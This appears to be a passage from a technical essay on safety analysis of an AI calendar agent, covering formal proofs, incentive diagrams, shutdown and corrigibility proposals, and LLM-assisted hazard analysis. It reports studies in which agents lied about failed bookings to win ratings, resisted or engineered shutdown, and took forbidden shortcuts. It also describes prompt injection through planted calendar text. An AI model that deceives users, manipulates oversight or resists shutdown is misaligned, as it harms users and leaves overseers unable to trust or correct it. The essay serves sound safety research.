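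A checker would be useful even before anyone builds the system, because some of the properties conflict. A subtask may start only after the subtasks it depends on have completed, and the host agent may respond only after it has started every subtask. Allegrini and colleagues describe a financial planner in which one agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk and a third invests $1,000. If the risk calculation depends on the market data, and gathering that data ends in a permanent error, which the properties allow, the risk calculation can never start. The host agent is then never allowed to respond, even to report the error. But another property requires it to respond eventually, so at least one of the properties has to change.

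### The code, and what a proof is worth

A proof about a formal model also depends on the code matching that formal model. The harness might check every email that the language model requests, but contain a retry function that contacts the mail service directly, a route missing from the formal model. Luckcuck describes tools that check C or Java programs directly, and others that generate code from a formal specification. Both make a mismatch less likely, but neither covers a calendar or mail service that another company runs. Robots' hardware can also differ from its model. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on a physical arm revealed the limits of the hardware.

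A proof can rule out a whole class of failures, whereas an outsider can usually get past an imperfect filter by trying often enough. If the harness fills in an email template and a checker has shown that no sequence of calls can put another event's details into the email, twenty thousand attempts by that route will do no better than one, however they are worded. The proof still assumes that the property, formal model, labels and code are right. To get past it, an outsider has to find a false assumption, and the team can list and check the assumptions in advance.

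Writing a property precisely is also useful in itself, because it exposes ambiguous or conflicting requirements. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, which advise drivers to stay a metre away from parked vehicles and forbid them to cross a double white line. On a narrow road with a badly parked car, a driver can't do both. Human drivers can decide what to do on the spot, but the designers of an autonomous car have to decide beforehand. Similarly, "directly followed" seems clear until somebody has to specify whether Bob or Dana gets the next email.

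## Proving what an agent's objective gives it reason to influence

Suppose a team has proved that the calendar agent can't move a meeting without the user's confirmation and can't put one event's details in an email about another. The agent still decides what to tell the user. If the mail service rejects Bob's notice, the permission rules allow the agent either to report the failure or to say that everything is settled. Now suppose the developers train the agent on users' star ratings. The reassuring message will usually earn more stars, so the agent's objective (the score its training pushes it to raise) rewards hiding the failure, even though the proof about permissions is correct.

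Model checking treated the language model as able to make any permitted call. Researchers who study objectives usually assume instead that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected score. They can then prove what such an idealised agent has reason to influence, without running it.

### Incentives as paths in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what when an agent makes a decision. The version in *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), has three kinds of node:

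- A decision node is what the agent chooses.
- A chance node, which the paper calls a structure node, is a fact about the world that the agent doesn't choose directly.
- A utility node is part of the agent's score.

Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent knows that fact when it chooses. This example diagram covers the moment after the mail service has rejected Bob's notice.

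| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service's reply | Chance | Nothing |
| Whether to try again, and what to tell the user | Decision | Mail service's reply |
| Whether Bob hears | Chance | Decision |
| What the user believes | Chance | Decision, whether Bob hears |
| How well the user slept | Chance | Nothing |
| Rating | Utility | What the user believes, how well the user slept |

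An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if its influence on $X$ matters to its score. To test for one, the analyst takes the best-scoring decision, changes only its effect on $X$, and sees whether the expected score changes. In symbols, the incentive exists if for some other decision $d$ and every optimal policy $\pi^*$ (a rule for choosing that maximises the expected score),

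$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

Here $U$ is the score and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent knows when it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the score if $X$ took the value that the decision $d$ would have given it, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects.

Suppose a second attempt to reach Bob would also fail, and users give five stars if they believe Bob knows and two if they learn he doesn't. The best-scoring message claims success and earns five stars. If only the user's belief changed, to the one an honest message would produce, the rating would be two. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on what the user believes.

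An analyst can look for such incentives without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that some choice of numbers would produce the incentive. If users gave five stars whatever they believed, the diagram would still contain the path, but there would be no incentive. Without a path, no numbers can produce the incentive, because either the decision doesn't affect $X$ or $X$ doesn't affect the score.

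The calendar agent's diagram has two paths:

- decision → whether Bob hears → what the user believes → rating
- decision → what the user believes → rating

The developers intended the first path. The second rewards the agent for reassuring the user whether or not Bob has heard. The user's sleep also affects the rating, but it isn't on a path because the agent can't change it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) replaced an earlier definition of incentives that included such variables, because that definition overstated what shapes an agent's decisions.

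Training can lead an agent to a path like the second one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model as a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error. The users, played by another language model, couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never attempted the booking. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would happen with real users, because the users were simulated.

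### An objective that cuts the path

Everitt and colleagues show how to remove an unwanted incentive from a system that recommends posts. If the score is the number of clicks, a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. The system may then raise its score by making users more emotional, since their clicks become easier to predict. They propose scoring the system on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't raise the score. The prediction has to exclude the influence of earlier posts, or the system is still rewarded for changing opinions.

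The calendar agent's developers could replace the rating with a point for each notice that the mail service's own record shows as delivered. The agent's decision would then affect the score only through the delivery of the notice. The user's beliefs would no longer be on a path from the decision to the score, so the agent would have nothing to gain by misleading the user.

An agent with no instrumental control incentive on the user's beliefs has nothing to gain by deceiving the user or by being honest. It may still mislead the user by accident, because instrumental control incentives don't cover side effects. If the developers want the agent to report failures, they have to require this separately.

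A new objective can also create new paths. If the agent can edit the delivery record, it can earn points without reaching anyone. If the developers add a point for every conflict that disappears from the calendar, the agent can earn it by deleting one of the two events. The permission layer can block that shortcut by requiring the user to confirm the deletion, so the two analyses are useful together.

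The criterion shows where an incentive could exist, but not its direction or strength. Suppose a user who learns of the failure phones Bob, and the developers also award a point for that. The user's belief is then on a path to the score again, but now the agent gains by telling the truth. Or suppose the developers keep the ratings and have the harness show the user which attendees have not been reached. A false report would then raise the score only a little, because the user would usually recognise it as false. The criterion would still give the same result as before, because the arrow from the decision to the user's belief remains.

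The analyst also has to know the real causes and the agent's real objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that some of the causes follow from the developers' own choices, which makes them easier to identify. But the ratings might appear only on a dashboard and never affect the agent's training or context. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an incentive outside the agent's decision problem doesn't change the agent's behaviour, however anyone describes the incentive.

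### When it pays to ask first

Formal analysis can also show when an agent gains by letting a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to benefit a human but doesn't know how much the human would value an action. The robot can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

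For the calendar agent, the action might be moving a meeting. Suppose that no guard forces the agent to ask, and that the move is worth +10 if the user would welcome it and −20 if not. Doing nothing, the equivalent of switching off, is worth 0. These numbers are invented. If the agent puts the chance of a welcome move at 0.6, acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2.$$

A faultless user allows the good move and stops the bad one, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the user gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, the user allows a good move with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Asking is then worth

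$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times (-20) = 1.8,$$

which is still the best option. The result changes when the agent is more confident.

| Chance that the move is welcome | Act at once | Do nothing | Ask a faultless user | Ask a user who is wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 6.35 |

At a confidence of 0.95, the agent loses 2.15 by asking the fallible user, so it no longer has an incentive to ask. With this user, asking is the best option only when the agent's confidence is between about 0.46 and 0.82. The agent does better by doing nothing below that range and by acting at once above it.

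Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a human who makes no mistakes, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The gain comes from the information in the human's answer. A user who approves without reading gives the robot no information, so asking this user at 0.6 is worth −2, the same as acting without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error.

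Deferring to a human isn't always desirable. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. Designers also can't simply make the agent very unsure of itself. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and it was ineffective when it had too little confidence.

A guard that makes the agent ask before every move stops it from acting at once, but does not remove the incentive behind doing so. At 0.95, the agent in the table would gain 2.15 if it could word the question so that the user always agreed, perhaps by leaving out that Bob's meeting is with an important client. The guard can check that the user said yes, but not whether the question was fair.

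The theorem also assumes that the agent already aims at the user's benefit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls giving an agent this aim a difficult open problem. An agent that maximises its ratings doesn't meet the condition. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' errors in describing what people value can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

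### Scenarios that exposed faults in shutdown proposals

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for an objective that would make an agent accept shutdown without trying to prevent or cause it. They also wanted the agent to do its normal work otherwise, and any software it builds to obey shutdown commands. In their formal model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The scoring rule $U_N$ covers normal work, and $U_S$ rewards shutting down.

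The simplest proposal uses the utility function $U_S$ if somebody presses the shutdown button and $U_N$ if nobody does. Suppose normal work has a utility of 10, shutting down has a utility of 4, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent expects a utility of 7. If it could deceive the programmers into never pressing the button, and doing so reduced its utility by 1, it would expect 9. If shutting down had a much higher utility than normal work, the agent would gain by causing a press, possibly by doing harm until the programmers reacted. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with a suitable manipulative action has an incentive to prevent a press when the reward for shutdown is low enough, and to cause one when it is high enough.

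A better proposal, known as utility indifference, adds a compensation to the shutdown score. After a first action $a_1$, the compensation is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1].$$

The agent then expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down when somebody does, and that it won't accept even a tiny loss in the value of its normal work to change the chance of a press. Despite these proofs, two scenarios exposed serious faults in the approach.

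In the first, the agent writes the software that controls the heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra work, it could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button. But the compensation cancels whatever the agent would lose under $U_S$ if the machines kept running, so the extra work would only lower its score. For the same reason, a calendar agent built this way wouldn't take even one step to make its queued emails stop when the user presses "stop".

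In the second scenario, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of normal work, given an unpressed button, is 10. The compensation gives the agent 10 after tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which shuts the agent down half the time and doesn't make heads more likely.

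The coin scenario is consistent with the proof. The theorem rules out manipulation that lowers the value of normal work, given that the button stays unpressed. The arm raises this value, so the theorem implies that the agent will build it. The mathematics was correct, but the property proved was narrower than the goal of never giving the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown.

Soares and colleagues also prove that no penalty in $U_S$ is large enough to fix the building-site scenario, because the compensation cancels it. Without the proof, the scenario might have looked like an odd case that a heavier penalty could fix.

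*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a scenario to criticise a more recent proposal. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between long and short runs, so that the agents would have no reason to resist shutdown. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. Thorstad describes a grid where pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five and lets the agent collect more coins. An agent with no preference presses the button only half the time, but it gets the maximum usefulness score either way, however many coins it misses by not pressing. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

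These examples show that scenarios and proofs can correct each other, but not how often they do. In *Corrigibility*, the same people came up with the scenarios and the proofs, without following a structured procedure like STPA. Later proposals need the same scrutiny. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argue that they can answer the worry that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five separate objectives, including deference to people and the task itself. A reviewer could start by testing both proposals with the machinery and coin examples.

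### Whether trained agents behave like idealised ones

The main objection to all these results is that a trained language model need not maximise any objective that its developers can write down. Training on ratings favours outputs that earn high ratings, but the resulting model may have learned to be polite, finish tasks or flatter users without pursuing ratings as a goal.

Krakovna and Kramár have tried to extend the theory to trained agents. Thorstad says they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any objective that fits its training, then construct new situations in which most of those objectives favour avoiding shutdown. He finds the assumption implausible because models generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if its training never mentioned one. He also argues that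 a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's preferences may well comply.

One reply is that an incentive analysis is useful even if the trained agent isn't a maximiser, because it shows which behaviour the training rewards. Williams and colleagues took a safety-trained model that almost always behaved well and trained it on user feedback, and it learned to lie about bookings. An analyst who had drawn the incentive diagram first could have predicted that risk.

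Another reply is that some current models do respond to incentives. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computer tasks, such as preventing a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. The models used a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

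| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs that used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and useful | Open | About 8% |
| Permitted but not useful | Open | About 0.5% |
| Forbidden but useful | Open | About 2% |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | About 18% |

The first two rows are the most informative, because permission is the same and only usefulness differs. An incentive analysis would predict a drop between them, and the drop was 7.6 percentage points. But two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the shortcuts, and two other models never took one. Even with the official procedure blocked, more than four in five runs ended without the shortcut. The theory therefore predicted the direction of the change much better than it would have predicted a typical model's behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that behaviour doesn't reveal a model's underlying goals.

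Apparent resistance to shutdown can have simpler causes. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three models, told to solve a series of maths problems, avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. An idealised agent that cared only about finishing the problems would also avoid shutdown. But when researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with clearer instructions on how to comply, the resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the original resistance.

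Cutting a path also gives a weaker guarantee for a trained agent than for the idealised agent in the theorem. The calendar agent's language model may already have learned to reassure people if its supplier trained it on their ratings. Replacing ratings with delivery records in the developers' own training removes the incentive there, but doesn't necessarily undo what the model learned earlier. The team can test for this by making the mail service reject Bob's notice and reading what the agent tells the user.

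## Using language models to do the analysis

A thorough analysis takes a lot of writing, especially for an agent with hundreds of tools. A language model can draft the entries quickly and cheaply, so some teams use one as the analyst. They give it four tasks, which differ in how easy the output is to check.

| Task | How to check the output | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing scenarios | Compare each one with the drawings, then act it out on a test copy of the agent | An engineer who knows the design, together with the people who would suffer the loss |
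| Proposing or validating threats | Try the attack on a test copy, or look up the setting that would stop it | The person responsible for security |
| Translating a requirement into a property | Example runs, translation back into plain language, a second formalisation | The person who set the requirement |
| Checking a plan against a property | Replay the plan in the formal model | Software, once people have approved the formal model and the property |

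These checks catch wrong entries but not missing ones. To estimate how much a language model misses, a team can first write some scenarios itself and then count how many of them the model finds. For the calendar agent, a good test scenario is the leak through event descriptions, which the original drawings left out.

### Proposing scenarios

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to apply a modified version of STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The analysis produced 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not have anticipated some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

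People then have to read hazards instead of writing them, and reading 1,159 at two minutes each would take one person about 39 hours. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o merge similar hazards under human supervision, which left 50. That is still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some entries aren't hazards as they define the term. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" names a missing feature and so assumes the solution. Hong and colleagues leave it to developers to judge which suggestions are relevant and important. They wrote a position paper and didn't measure how good the suggestions were.

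Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of a language model's analysis in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's brakes, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios as correct and useful. Earlier studies they cite found about half of the outputs correct, or fewer.

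The count of 49 is less impressive than it looks because the lists included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. One is "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The annotators rated all 22 as correct and useful, and without them the count would be 27 out of 50. Raeisdanaei and colleagues correctly argue that a scenario can be valid without tracing back to a particular command, but it still has to concern the system being analysed. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the example in training, because it comes from the *STPA Handbook*.

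Chatbots do worse when they have to do the whole analysis alone. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on STPA and on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither chatbot applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier outputs. Failing to follow up is serious in STPA because every unsafe control action has to trace back to a hazard, and every hazard to a loss.

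If a simulator is available, it can do some of the checking. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a tool for testing autonomous systems. One language model proposes unusual scenarios, and a second, independent one criticises them. A simulation then shows how the system copes, and the tool uses the results to write similar scenarios or try something new. The calendar agent is easy to simulate because it needs only a test calendar and a fake mail service. A tester can have the mail service reject Bob's notice and see what the agent does next, but a person still has to decide whether the result counts as a loss.

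### Analysing the analysis tool

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* avoids the chatbots' broken chains because ordinary software, not the language model, decides which slots the analysis must fill. But the language model drafts the control structure, so the analysis omits any controller the model overlooks. The developers ran the tool with models from five companies on a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a team that used only one model wouldn't know how much its choice of model had affected the result.

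A DeepSeek model's answers for eight cells broke off partway, and the software recorded those cells as "not applicable". It also logged the failures, but a reader who saw only the label would assume that the cells had been analysed.

The developers then applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found include unlogged calls to the language model, results attributed to the wrong model version, and reports sent with unresolved errors. An adversary could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, which amounts to prompt injection. The developers used these hazards to derive 21 rules for writing an analysis and eight for running the tool. One rule for running the tool blocks the PDF and email versions of a report until the automatic checks find no errors or an engineer gives a reason for overriding them.

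The 21 writing rules were tested on 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation. The rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. Specific rules therefore seem worth writing. However, the score measures good conduct, so a model that scores well can still miss hazards.

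The developers also claim that a strong language model can derive the eight rules for running the tool from the tool's own description. Two Claude models together found all eight, and two weaker OpenAI models found three. This is weak evidence that the models derived the rules, because the rules were already in their instructions and a keyword search decided what counted as found. The models weren't just repeating their instructions, though, since the keywords almost never appeared when they analysed a car's brake under the same rules. In another early test, the number of rules found jumped once the instructions contained the full set. The developers report that this effect disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. The weaker pair then found six of the eight rules with none in its instructions and three with all of them. Anyone comparing language models as analysts should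 run each of them several times.

### Judging threats

A language model can also help people decide which threats on a list are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes an experiment designed for practitioners and reports a first pilot with 41 master's students. Each student judged ten real and ten bogus threats to two common software tasks, updating code on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes. Some had a data-flow diagram, some had to consult GPT-3.5 turbo (an early ChatGPT model), some had both and some had neither. The last column below is calculated from the averages in the other two.

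| Help available | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the language model alone accepted more of the real threats but also more of the bogus ones, so they did barely better overall than students with no help. Everyone who used the language model took its first piece of advice. These groups were small and reported less knowledge of security, which may explain part of the difference. The pilot used GPT-3.5 turbo, which is much weaker than current models. Its results are more useful as a warning about how people take advice than as a measure of the advice's quality.

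A language model given only the design often has to guess whether a threat is real, because the answer depends on a setting that the design doesn't include. For example, Bob can read the user's other appointments only if the user has shared the whole calendar with him, rather than individual events. An administrator can look this up in a minute.

To keep reviewers from simply agreeing with the language model, a team can have them write down their own verdicts before they see the model's advice. The team can also add a few threats it knows to be false to the list, as was done in the experiment, and count how many the reviewers accept.

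### Why 24.8% and 96.3% can both be right

Published results on translation into formal notation seem to contradict each other. A 2026 review by Dantas and colleagues reports that language models got only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language right. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-5.

The lower figures come from *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). They gave language models the permitted actions and written descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms. The models had to write the starting state and the goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that planning software could solve the puzzle. An algorithm then compared each translation with a correct one, allowing for the many ways of writing the same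 goal.

| GPT-4o's translations that | Share |
|---|---|
| Had valid syntax | 96.1% |
| Also described a solvable puzzle | 94.4% |
| Also described the right puzzle | 24.8% |

In about 70 cases out of 100, a planner would therefore have found a correct solution to the wrong puzzle. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, after extra training on examples from the benchmark. Zuo and colleagues also tested o1-mini and two smaller Gemma models. The models often declared types of object that these versions of the puzzles don't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error, so some of the failures came from using the wrong dialect rather than from misstating the puzzle. All the models date from 2024, and later ones may do much better.

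Ramani and colleagues gave GPT-5 a planning problem and a proposed plan, had it write a formal model and a property, and ran a model checker on them. They didn't compare the translation with a correct one. They only recorded whether the checker's verdict on the plan, valid or invalid, was right. The 96.3% is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of plans judged valid that really were) with recall $R$ (the share of valid plans judged valid):

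$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.9944 \times 0.9334}{0.9944 + 0.9334} \approx 0.963.$$

A wrong translation can still give the right verdict. Suppose a plan for the calendar agent has to move Bob's meeting and notify him, but the translation leaves out the notification. The translation still correctly accepts a plan that does both and rejects a plan that does neither, but it wrongly accepts a plan that moves the meeting without notifying Bob. The translation is wrong by the first study's standard, while by the second's it gives the right answer for two of these three plans.

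The scores also exclude the 6.9% of cases in which GPT-5 wrote something the checker couldn't process. Counting these as failures would lower its accuracy from 95.9% to about 89%. The choice of model matters even more, because GPT-4o's accuracy on the same task was only 52%, barely better than chance. Some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent, but Ramani and colleagues don't report how many, so the 96.3% doesn't show how often GPT-5 translated correctly. Both studies tested goals that a plan should reach, not safety requirements such as "never send Bob private details".

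### A wrong formula that the checker proves

Take the requirement "Bob must hear about every change to his meeting". The correct formula is $\mathbf{AG}(p \to \mathbf{AF}\,\neg p)$, where $p$ means that Bob is still waiting to hear. A language model might instead write

$$\mathbf{AF}\,\neg p,$$

which looks reasonable because it seems to say that Bob eventually stops waiting. The formula parses, and the checker proves it immediately. But at the start nothing has changed, so Bob isn't waiting and the formula is already true. It would still be true if someone removed `send_email` from the agent altogether.

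A less obvious mistake is $\mathbf{AG}(p \to \mathbf{EF}\,\neg p)$, which uses $\mathbf{EF}$ ("on at least one run") instead of $\mathbf{AF}$ ("on every run"). The checker proves this formula too, because the agent can always call `send_email`, even if it never does.

One way to expose such mistakes is to write short example runs, ask the person who set the requirement which are acceptable, and check the formula on each run separately. Every run in this table ends with the agent calling `list_events` forever.

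| Run | Acceptable? | $\mathbf{AF}\,\neg p$ | $\mathbf{AG}(p \to \mathbf{EF}\,\neg p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | True | True |
| Move the meeting, email Bob | Yes | True | True |
| Move the meeting | No | True | False |
| Move the meeting, email Bob, move it again | No | True | False |

The two unacceptable runs show that $\mathbf{AF}\,\neg p$ is wrong. A team that tried only acceptable runs would have kept it. None of the runs shows that the other formula is wrong, because "on every run" and "on at least one run" mean the same thing when there is only one run to consider.

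Translating the formula back into plain language does expose the error. The translation reads "Whenever Bob is waiting, the agent could still tell him," but the requirement was that the agent will tell him. The translator, whether a person or a language model, should see only the formula and the meanings of its symbols, because a translator that has seen the original requirement may repeat it and miss the difference.

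The team can also have a second person or a different language model formalise the requirement independently. The result might be $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{AF}\,\neg p$, which looks different from the correct formula but means the same, so checking both formulas on the same formal model is more informative than comparing their text. On the original transition system, $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{AF}\,\neg p$ fails and both mistranslations hold, so the disagreement shows that somebody has misread the requirement.

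Two formalisations can agree and still be wrong. Neither $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{AF}\,\neg p$ nor the correct formula sets a deadline, so both allow an email that arrives after the meeting. The symbol $p$ also becomes 0 as soon as the agent calls `send_email`, even if the mail service rejects the message. The example runs should therefore describe what happens to Bob in ordinary words, such as "the mail service rejects the notice and Bob turns up at noon". The person who set the requirement can reject that run without knowing logic, and the team then has to correct the formal model.

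### Checking a plan

Ramani and colleagues also had the language models judge the plans directly, without a formal model. This raised GPT-5's F1 score from 96.3% to 99.65% and GPT-4o's from 51% to 80%, and it was about three times as fast for GPT-5. On this dataset, translating into a formal model mostly added another step where errors could occur.

Formal checking is still worthwhile because people can inspect a formal model, whereas they have to take a bare verdict on trust. But this only helps if somebody does inspect the model, and nobody will inspect a new one for every plan. For the calendar agent, the team can write one formal model, review it carefully and keep it. Each plan is then a list of tool calls that ordinary software can replay step by step, without translation or a language model. A language model's opinion is still useful for questions that the formal model leaves out,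 such as whether a notice is rudely worded.

### When the analyst and the agent share a language model

Suppose the agent's language model doesn't recognise the calendar entry "HRT review" as a medical appointment. An analyst built on the same model will probably also leave it off the list of private details, and may find nothing wrong if it judges the agent's email to Bob. Say the agent's model overlooks one private entry in ten. Adding a reviewer that makes mistakes just as often, but independently, would reduce that to one in a hundred, whereas a reviewer that misses exactly the same entries would leave it at one in ten.

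*Who Analyses the Analyser?* offers some evidence of such overlap. When the tool analysed its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 matched 17 of the 21 writing rules and Claude Sonnet 4 matched 16. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about one rule in common, since $21 \times \tfrac{4}{21} \times \tfrac{5}{21} \approx 0.95$, but they had three in common. This was a single run with a keyword search, and some rules may be harder to match, so the result is only weak evidence of shared blind spots.

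Habits learned in training can also carry over to the analysis. If training on ratings has made the agent's language model tend to reassure users, an analyst built on the same model may also reassure the team. Dantas and colleagues similarly argue that a language model reviewing its own plans can justify an unsafe plan as well as produce one.

Using another company's language model for the analysis should help, but probably only partly, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Any language model that reads the calendar's invitations may also follow instructions planted in them. It is safer to add different kinds of checks, such as a model checker, a fake mail service and an administrator's list of permissions. These have their own faults, but none relies on a language model knowing what "HRT" means.

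## What experiments show each method finds and misses

Human analysts have blind spots too, and researchers have measured some of them. Most participants were students, and a few were engineers. They all analysed conventional systems, such as train doors and a newspaper's publishing software, so the results apply to AI agents only by analogy.

Here, precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the analysts report. Recall is much harder to measure because somebody has to know all the real problems beforehand.

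### STPA against two older techniques

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. A fault tree is like an attack tree, but with failures in place of an attacker's actions. The analyst puts a hazard at the top and works down to the combinations of failures that would cause it.

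The subjects were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used each technique once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The students had two hours of training before each task and two hours for the task. At the end, each group agreed on one list of safety requirements for the software.

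| Technique | Mean "recall" | Mean share of requirement types covered | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated "recall" by dividing the number of requirements from each technique by the number from all three, so the three figures add up to 1. They are shares of the requirements the students reported, not of all the requirements that existed. Each technique would have scored about 0.33 whether every group had found all the requirements or only one in ten.

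STPA produced the longest lists of requirements, about a third longer than FMEA's and nearly twice as long as those from fault trees. The formula gives poor and good requirements the same weight, so a longer list isn't always better.

The third column partly addresses this by counting types of requirement, such as those that deal with missing input or missing feedback. STPA also did best here, but some of the types come from Leveson's book on the theory behind STPA, which may have given it an advantage. Still, the groups using STPA missed an average of three in ten types that somebody in the experiment reported. Some types may not apply to every system, and the participants were beginners, but the result casts some doubt on Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find.

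In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment, STPA also found more requirements per minute, about 10% more than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees. These figures come from dividing the average share of requirements found by the average time taken. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured efficiency by time alone, so they conclude that the older techniques, which took less time, seem more efficient. The groups using STPA took 116 of the 120 minutes available, so they may have had more to find when the time ran out.

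All the differences in "recall" were statistically significant, but the comparison depends on only nine lists, one for each technique on each of the three systems, so luck may explain part of the result. Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain STPA's lead, because the five students who had studied safety analysis before knew fault trees or FMEA.

This modestly supports starting with STPA for the calendar agent, but it doesn't show how many of the agent's hazards a team would miss.

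### STRIDE and the threats that students overlook

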